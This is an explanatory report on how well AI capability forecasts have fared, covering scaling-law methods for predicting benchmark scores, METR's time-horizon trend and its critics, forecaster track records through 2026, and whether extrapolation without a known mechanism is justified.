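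The choice of text for measuring loss also affected the results. To compare models trained on different data, researchers measure their loss on the same text, called validation data. Lourie's team compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of questions about a passage. When the validation data came from C4, the RedPajama models appeared to do better at a given loss. When it was program code, the C4 models appeared to do better, so a developer could have favored either collection depending on the validation data.

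Research groups did not always find the same trends, even when they used the same training and validation data. Two groups trained models on C4 and tested them on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. One group's scores followed a clean curve, while the other's changed direction. The groups used different model designs and question formats, and one offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's scores showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

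The 39% figure is the share of tasks in one collection that fit a particular kind of formula. It is not a general success rate for forecasts, and it doesn't measure how far off a forecast would have been. Lourie and colleagues classed steep S-shaped improvement as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate. They also say that better ways of measuring and fitting may make these forecasts more reliable.

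At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results under controlled conditions. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, all with the same design and mixture of data, and predicted scores directly from computing power:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, and A and α are fitted for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled Q so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The formula resembles OpenAI's, but it uses the logarithm of the overall score, whereas OpenAI averaged the logarithms for separate problems.

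This formula produces an S-shaped curve, in which gains grow at first and then shrink. If α is 0.2, for example, the left side shrinks by about 37% each time computing power increases tenfold. A model that starts with a score of 5% would then reach about 15%, 30%, 47%, 62% and 74% after successive tenfold increases.

Krajewski's team fitted the formula to their smaller training runs and used it to predict the performance of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computing power. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. Errors ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step approach had errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points. The researchers say the two-step approach did worse because any error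 in predicting the loss carries over into the second step and grows there.

The Apple and New York University results are compatible because the teams tested different things. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data and training method fixed, extrapolated over a short range and excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. Lourie's team counted tasks with no usable trend, and compared models trained on different data by different groups. When Krajewski's team trained a second set of models on C4 alone, the formula still fitted eight general benchmarks, but maths and coding scores stayed near chance. Krajewski's team concludes that scores become predictable only above a scale that differs from task to task, and only for a fixed mixture of data.

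A developer can therefore probably predict how a somewhat larger version of its current model will do on tests where scores are already improving. An outsider who compares models from several companies has much weaker grounds for a forecast. Neither can use the formula to predict an ability on which models still score at chance.

### Forecasts that use more information

Several methods published in 2026 use more information about each model than its average loss or latest score. Hu and colleagues' neural network forecast scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 points. They found that about 90% of its improvement over the S-shaped formula came from using a flexible network that could learn from a model's past scores, and the other 10% came from the probabilities of separate tokens.

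Their network also estimates its own uncertainty, which few of these methods do and which helps a developer decide whether a forecast is reliable enough to act on. It gives a range that should contain the true score 80% of the time, and in the tests it did so 77.6% of the time. On 13 tasks that the researchers had left out of its training, the network had a lower error than formulas fitted to those same tasks. But it needs the first fifth of a training run, so it covers at most a fivefold increase in computing power, and a developer has to pay for that fifth before using it.

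Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measure how well a model predicts a correct solution written by an expert or a stronger model. They feed the solution to the model and measure its predictions at each token, such as whether the solution's next token was among the model's five most likely choices. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict many of the right steps, given the steps before them. The researchers combine ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 candidate proxy metrics, then choose the one that extrapolates best within the early part of training.

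The proxy metric was tested on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Versions of the model from the first 80,000 training steps were used to predict its scores on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further into training. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from computing power. But on five of the ten benchmarks, one of these simpler forecasts was more accurate. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the proxy metric was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from computing power was almost exactly right.

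All of these scores came from a single model's training run, so Patel and colleagues have yet to show that the method can predict a large model's performance from small models. The ten benchmarks were also fairly easy. The researchers showed that proxy metrics change smoothly on harder reasoning problems, but did not use them to forecast scores on those problems.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* forecasts attainable performance instead of single scores. The researchers used thousands of open models to estimate the score that 98% of models should fall below at each level of computing power. They fitted this boundary to models released in one period and checked it against models from the next.

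On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That figure is not the margin of error for predicting a particular model's score, because the boundary describes only what the best developers are likely to achieve. The researchers compared old and new models only where their computing power overlapped, so the test shows that the boundary held for later models of similar size, but not whether it would hold for larger ones.

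The boundary for difficult maths problems kept moving upward. In a related analysis, the researchers estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters could score about 3% on these problems near the start of their data and about 94% by the end, in early 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the equivalent rise was from 15% to 52%. A forecaster who relied on model size alone would have been badly wrong about maths, because developers found much better ways to train models of the same size.

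### Predicting abilities that small models lack

All of these methods work best when the models in the fit can already do some of the task. Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability would first appear, using only models that still scored close to chance. Their method uses finetuning, or training a finished model further on examples of one task. They found that a finetuned model starts to improve at a task at a higher loss, and so earlier in pretraining, than a model that has only seen a few examples in its prompt. Finetuning on more examples makes the improvement start even earlier.

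The forecast has three steps:

1. The researchers take versions of a small model from different points in its pretraining and finetune each one on different numbers of examples.
2. For each number of examples, they find the loss at which scores start to rise. They fit a formula for how this threshold moves as the number of examples, D, changes: threshold = k × (log D)^α + c.
3. They extend the formula down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should start to show the ability without any finetuning.

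"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" tested its formula on four benchmarks with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. It fitted the formula to models with 3 billion parameters, which still scored near chance, and checked the predictions against models with 7 billion and 13 billion, which scored above chance. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss threshold for emergence was within 0.1 nats of the true one.

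To see how early they could predict the threshold, the researchers then removed the most advanced versions of the small model from the fit. They could still predict it from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to pass it on MMLU, and 3.9 times less on GSM8K. The figures were only 1.9 on CommonsenseQA and 2.3 on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year, so even the MMLU result would give less than a year's warning.

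Snell and colleagues made one forecast whose answer nobody knew. Even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of APPS, a difficult set of programming problems. They predicted that the ability would appear after loss fell by another 0.15 nats, which they estimated would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, and probably between 250 billion and 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size, so the forecast remains untested. If 0.15 nats separates a model with 70 billion parameters from one with 325 billion, an error of 0.1 nats could change the predicted size by a factor of two or more, so 0.1 nats is a generous margin for counting a forecast as a success.

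Finetuning also requires plenty of examples, which are easy to get for school maths but harder to get for an ability that combines many skills over a long task. The researchers note that training on a narrow set of examples may work less well for such abilities.

The most recent method replaces finetuning with hints. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford University make a test easier by degrees until even small models can answer some of the questions. They may show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. They can also blend the model's predictions for each token with those of a stronger model that has the solution in front of it. They then fit one formula to all the scores:

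score = L + (A − L) / (1 + e^−(b1·C + b2·H + b3))

C is the logarithm (base 10) of computing power, H is the amount of help, and L and A are the lowest and highest scores the curve can reach. The full version also includes a minimum score, so the curve can stay flat before it starts to rise. Because the formula adds the effects of C and H, more help can substitute for more computing power. For instance, if b1 is 2 and b2 is 4, raising H by 0.5 has the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing power. To forecast a large model's normal score, the researchers enter its computing power and set H to zero.

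One test of the blending method used Delphi, a series of open models trained in the same way at different sizes. The formula was fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 operations, which solved 2% or less of the problems in GSM8K without help. It predicted the score of a model trained with 1,000 times more computing power to within 3 percentage points of the true figure, 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same small models' unaided scores missed by 13 points. Adding models trained with up to 10^22 operations to the standard fit reduced its error only to 12 points.

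The median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without them, across Delphi and four families of post-trained models on three benchmarks of maths and expert knowledge. The standard method, which uses no hints, was sometimes badly wrong. When it was fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would solve nearly all the problems from a maths contest, but that model scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

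This is the best evidence so far that small models can contain usable information about an ability they do not yet show. But all the large models already existed, and the researchers left out any combination of model family and benchmark on which every model scored zero, because the prediction would be trivial. A real forecaster cannot know in advance whether a larger model will succeed. Without the excluded cases, the tests do not show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

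The results were also sensitive to chance in training. On Delphi, van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the scores of several models trained from different random seeds for most model sizes, and their nine forecasts were off by an average of 3.3 points. With only one model at each size, which is all most developers have, the average error rose to 10.2 points. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem, which may not exist for the abilities governments most want to know about.

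### Range and accuracy compared

The errors in the table measure different things, so a smaller figure does not always mean a better method. Only OpenAI and the PassUntil team clearly fixed a prediction in advance and then checked it, and in both cases the smaller models could already do the task at least occasionally. No one has done the same for an ability that the smaller models lacked. Snell and colleagues made such a forecast for APPS, but nobody has trained the model needed to test it.

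| Method | Range of extrapolation | Error | Prediction fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rates on selected coding problems (OpenAI) | At least 1,000 times the computing power | Very small on the one group with a published graph | Yes |
| PassUntil | Small models to one with 2.4 billion parameters | 0.05% | Yes |
| Two-step forecast for Llama 3 | About 10,000 times the computing power | Slight underestimate | Published with the result |
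| Direct formula (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to 6.7 times the computing power | 2.0 points on average | No |
| Finetuning (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computing power | Within 0.1 nats of the threshold | No, except for the untested APPS forecast |
| Neural predictor (Hu and colleagues) | From the first 20% of a training run to the rest | 1.99 points on average | No |
| Proxy metrics (Patel and colleagues) | About 18 times the computing power, within one training run | 2.4 points on average | No |
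| Boundary for the best models (*Prescriptive Scaling*) | Later models with similar computing power | Share of models below the boundary within 2 points of target on four of six benchmarks | No |
| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Up to 1,000 times the computing power in the main Delphi test | Within 3 points in that test; median of 4.3 points across all families | No |

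## How forecasts from trends over time have fared

Few of the researchers who predicted a large model's scores from smaller models committed to their predictions in advance. People who extend the capability trend over time do so more often, since they usually name a figure and a future date. Most of them have guessed too low since early 2025. A prominent argument that progress might soon level off has also fared badly so far.

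### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known capability trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the time horizon as a measure of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task step by step. METR had noticed that agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together, so the length of task they can finish should be a useful indicator of their ability.

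METR now has a suite of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If nobody has tried or finished a task, a researcher estimates the time. Each model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt pass or fail.

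METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve to each model's results. Written without logarithms, the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. Fitting the curve gives h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and β is 0.6, for example, the model should succeed on about 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 100-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

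A ten-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish a task several times faster. The model's even odds of success at that length are an average across tasks, so its odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

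METR finds the trend by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fitting a straight line. A straight line on this graph means exponential growth, and its slope shows how long the horizon takes to double.

### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, used more tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models from 2023 onwards. In November 2026 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements again, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. By then the doubling time was about 3.6 months, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can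 Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

| Estimate published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | from 2023 | 131 days (between 107 and 161) | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | recent leading models | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

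Forecasts depend heavily on the growth rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5.3 hours. After a year of growth, that would be about 17 hours at the oldest rate, 37 hours if it doubled every 131 days, and 54 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months.

These figures don't all cover the same period. Over the whole period since 2019, the January 2026 update gave the same doubling time as the old task suite, 196 days. The faster figures come from fitting the trend only to later models, which suggests that progress really did speed up. Even on the old suite, the doubling time for models from 2024 onwards was 109 days.

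But the new tasks also shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time for models from 2023 onwards, from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. A forecaster who treated the whole change from seven months to 131 days as acceleration would have overstated how much progress sped up.

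### Errors near the top of the task suite

The estimates are least certain for the best models, which matter most to a forecast. Opus 4.5's horizon could have been anywhere from 2.8 to 12 hours. The February 2026 estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The intervals are wide because few tasks are long enough to challenge these models. In the January suite, only 31 tasks took 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. If a model solves most of the long tasks, METR has little data on the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

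Reasonable adjustments to the analysis also change the figures. METR reports that Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7 when METR leaves out tasks whose descriptions are public. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

Failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower. Without them, it dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

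The human times are rough too. By METR's estimate, 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries this uncertainty through to the final results. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number raises or lowers the trend line without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

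Equal steps on the graph may not be equal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. In data from 228 tasks and 26 systems, difficulty barely changed between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour. The nearly flat difficulty in this range may have inflated the growth rate in those years, but it can't account for the growth since.

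*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a broader version of this objection. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI capability has units like that, so whether progress looks exponential depends on which measure is on the vertical axis. This is a good reason not to read "doubling" as a doubling of intelligence, but it matters less if the goal is only to predict METR's next measurement.

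### The forecast that progress would level off

In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, two of them at its Wharton School, used METR's own data to argue that growth might soon stop. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that METR had counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Instead of an exponential they fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

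h = γ / (1 + e^−(δ1·d + δ2))

Here d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ1 and δ2 set the steepness and timing of the rise. The curve rises faster until its inflection point, then slows. Ge and colleagues found that this point had already passed, on 6 June 2025, although METR had said that any such point lay far in the future.

They did not state the ceiling this implies, but it can be roughly estimated. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, and the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of 90 to 110 minutes on the suite they used, so the ceiling would be between three and four hours.

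The sigmoid fitted the data much better by mean squared error, with 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. But this measure gives most of the weight to the latest models. An error of 10% on a 160-minute horizon adds 256 to the sum of squared errors, while an error of 100% on a 4-minute horizon adds only 16. Ge's team had chosen the sigmoid to minimise this error, whereas METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal percentage errors equal weight. Ge's team acknowledges that this makes the comparison unfair.

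Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason why growth might have looked exponential. In their second model, a system's horizon is the product of two technologies:

h = γ1 × b(d) × (1 + γ2 × r(d))

Here b(d) is the ability of the base model, r(d) is the quality of its reasoning, and γ1 and γ2 are fitted constants. Each function follows its own sigmoid. A sigmoid first grows at a nearly constant percentage rate, so the product does too. When base models begin to level off, reasoning is still improving quickly, which keeps the product rising. Growth stops once the last technology has levelled off, unless another arrives. The researchers proved this pattern for a simplified product of evenly spaced sigmoids.

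In the fitted version, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

Ge and colleagues said their aim was to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they called continued exponential progress plausible. They tested their curves only on the data they had used to fit them, their two-part model had more parameters than METR's line, and they had no independent evidence that the effects of the two technologies multiply. They asked others to compare the competing models as new data came in.

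METR's estimates exceeded the simple sigmoid's implied ceiling from the start. Its estimate for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, although the confidence interval reached down to 110 minutes. METR had published that estimate in December 2025, too late for the list of models that Ge's team used. On 20 February, 11 days after the date on the paper, METR added Opus 4.6. The bottom of that model's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was well above the ceiling, and so was the 7-hour estimate without the public tasks. By November the leading models could do tasks about ten times longer than the ceiling.

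The two-part model held up longer because it predicted no levelling off before the summer. In November, time horizons were a working week long and doubling every 3.6 months, so its forecast of a plateau also looks wrong. This is less clear, though, because METR had changed its tasks by then and only a few months had passed since the predicted levelling off.

The paper's forecast was conditional on no further breakthrough, so a defender could also say that some new technology has arrived since February. That would save the theory but make it hard to use, because a forecaster would need to know in advance what counts as a breakthrough and when to expect one. Ge and colleagues leave this question to experts in the field.

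METR objects to sigmoids because the early part of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential, so slight differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. The Wharton case supports this objection, since adding measurements of a few more models eliminated the implied ceiling.

### Compounding errors as a possible cause

A different explanation of the trend starts from the errors agents make at each step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) shows that small gains in single-step accuracy can compound into exponential growth in the length of task a model completes.

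Suppose an agent fails at each step with probability e and can't recover from a mistake. It has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/e steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and about 138 at 0.5%. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the agent can finish half the time, even though an improvement from 99% to 99.5% accuracy would hardly show on an ordinary test.

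This explains how modest progress could produce METR's graph, but not why error rates should keep halving at a steady pace. Its simplest form, in which the chance of failure is the same at every step, also fits METR's results poorly. Under that assumption, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was only a little over one hour, and the alternative curves METR tried at most doubled that.

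GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks also suggest that agents lack particular skills as well as making random mistakes. It always solved some of these tasks and always failed others, whereas random mistakes alone would give it a similar chance on each. A forecaster who knew only the agents' error rate per step would miss these gaps in skill.

### How individual forecasters scored

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, has publicly checked one of her own forecasts. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median higher because recent growth might have been faster.

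The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came about five weeks later. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it was still possible to measure them.

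If a working week is about 40 hours, the November result is near the top of Cotra's original range and well below the revised guess from March. The January median was too low by less than one doubling, or under three months of progress at the current rate. The March revision seems so far to have been too high by a larger factor. However, METR used different tasks for the November measurement, and the year has a few weeks left.

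Cotra also doubts that the measure will keep its meaning for very long tasks. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, but a project that takes one person a month can often be split into parts, and a project of several years nearly always can. If agents can complete 80-hour tasks and divide up the work, they might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a project benefit from an understanding of the whole that no set of instructions captures.

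A larger set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Todd (2026) scored some of these forecasts, including those Todd made as a panel member, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Epoch AI ran a separate survey about progress in 2025 and reported the outcome in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

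| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, end of 2025 (Epoch AI survey) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer, end of 2025 (Epoch AI survey) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
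| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so the typical forecasts were further off than the table shows. Only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of 60% or more on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, including MMLU.

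Todd gives two reasons for guessing too low. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends, and the fast one continued. Todd also misjudged how scores rise from a low level. If one advance doubles a score from 2% to 4%, an equal advance would take a score of 10% to about 20%, but it is easy to add 2 points again and predict 12%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since.

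The direction of the errors is striking, but they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue all rose partly because the faster trend continued, so a forecaster who didn't expect that would have underestimated all of them. For the same reason, the record overstates the skill of forecasters who expected fast progress. Todd judges that the leaders of AI companies did fairly well, if one allows 6 to 18 months for what they expected in six. Actual progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very rapidly.

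Forecasters underestimated some things, but most of them, Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

### Surprises in mathematics and hacking

The largest recorded miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. Todd adds that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

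LEAP's experts came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. An early success is consistent with that forecast, but if the experts thought the first solution was equally likely to come in any of the 15 years, they gave it only a 4% chance of coming in the first. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did expect this kind of progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

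Even a good trend line for maths benchmarks would not have shown when a model would solve a famous open problem. The questions in FrontierMath have known answers, and Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving such questions and having a new idea. No model had yet solved a famous open problem, so nobody could chart how FrontierMath scores translated into open problems solved. Forecasters had to guess what score a model would need, knowing only the scores of models that fell short.

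Progress in AI hacking has brought smaller surprises of the same kind. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. It was less clear whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws.

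Forecasts of the same model's general ability fared better. On 7 April, before METR had measured the model, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours by comparing the overall capability scores of 19 earlier models with their time horizons. METR added Mythos Preview to its graph a month later, with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. The prediction was at the limit of what METR could measure, so nobody can score it exactly.

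Like average loss, a general index can be predictable when particular abilities are not. This helps someone who wants to know roughly how capable next year's models will be, but not a security agency that has to patch its systems before models can break into them, since seven months is a long time for the agency to be unprepared.

Progress has also varied with how developers train their models. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve without outside tools and that developers have not made a focus of reinforcement learning. But it had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed an acceleration.

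### Test tasks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely people share METR's graph, often with the suggestion, which METR rejects, that AI may soon replace a large part of human knowledge work. METR's tasks are clearly specified and a program can mark them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. The people METR times are also new to each task, so an employee who knows the code would often need less time. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program ran tests on it.

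In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam tries to measure the gap between METR's tasks and real work, using data that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the 80% time horizon it would be expected to have on METR's tasks, then compares this with the 80% horizon in the company's data. The expected horizon is 33 times longer than the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than the one in Google's.

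For the best models available on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so the companies' own estimates are about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's trend would predict. If that continues, forecasts based on METR's graph will diverge further from performance on real work each month, even if they predict the graph perfectly.

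This is the most serious criticism of the trend, because it uses data from the workplaces where rapid progress should show first. But the size of the ratio depends on several doubtful steps. Naam responds to the objections that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the right measure to convert, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible.

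The conversion probably matters. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, and the figure is hard to reconcile with other evidence. METR's 80% horizon reached three hours in April, so a rise to 26.7 hours by September would mean doubling about every seven weeks, twice as fast as the November estimate. In late October, Todd still thought a forecast of six hours for the end of the year was on track. If the true figure was six hours, its ratio to OpenAI's estimate falls from 133 to about 30, which is still a very large gap.

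Anthropic has published much less about its internal use of AI, so outsiders can't tell whether its models do better at real work. Naam blames the company for this and notes that Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence from a report on how much AI is speeding up its research.

Impossible tasks could lower a model's measured horizon by a surprising amount. Take the earlier example of a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Suppose that 15% of the tasks staff give it, at every length, are impossible to complete as described. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the model now has to complete about 94% of the possible ones. By METR's formula, it can do that only for tasks of about six minutes or less, so its 80% horizon drops tenfold although its ability is the same.

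That example shows that an 80% horizon from tidy tests can differ enormously from one based on everyday requests for reasons unrelated to skill, though it doesn't show how many of the companies' tasks were impossible. The reason may not matter much to someone deciding whether to hand work to a model, because badly specified requests are part of most jobs, and people can often notice the problem and ask about it.

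OpenAI has acknowledged part of the gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review's reporting, says OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret this.

METR's November update also tested models' judgment. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks matter because many people extend the trend to AI doing its own research, and a researcher has to choose which questions are worth asking and often waits months to find out whether the choice was good.

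METR described models' work on designing evaluations as "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But nobody can extrapolate a trend from two verbal ratings a year apart, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain difficult to establish.

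## Whether justified extrapolation needs a known mechanism

Some forecasts of AI capabilities have come true although nobody could explain the pattern behind them. A sceptic can accept this and still argue that the forecasters' confidence was unjustified, just as a gambler can win five bets in a row without having had a good reason to place them. Whether the sceptic is right depends on when past cases justify a conclusion about new ones, which is an old problem in philosophy.

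### The sceptical argument

The case against capability forecasts has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Which abilities a model has depends on mechanisms inside it.
2. Nobody understands these mechanisms well enough to say when they will form.
3. A pattern with an unknown cause gives no warning of its own failure.
4. A forecast deserves trust only if there is reason to think that the conditions behind the pattern will persist.
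5. Therefore, forecasts of AI capabilities do not deserve trust.

Baherwani and colleagues showed in an experiment with attention patterns that a single ability depends on what happens inside the model. But researchers can't yet use such knowledge to predict when a new ability will appear.

But the argument moves from mechanisms inside a model to the conditions behind a pattern, and these may be different things. METR's time-horizon trend, for example, depends on investors' willingness to pay for larger training runs, the supply of chips and the number of researchers looking for better methods. Someone can have good evidence about all of these without knowing how any model adds two numbers.

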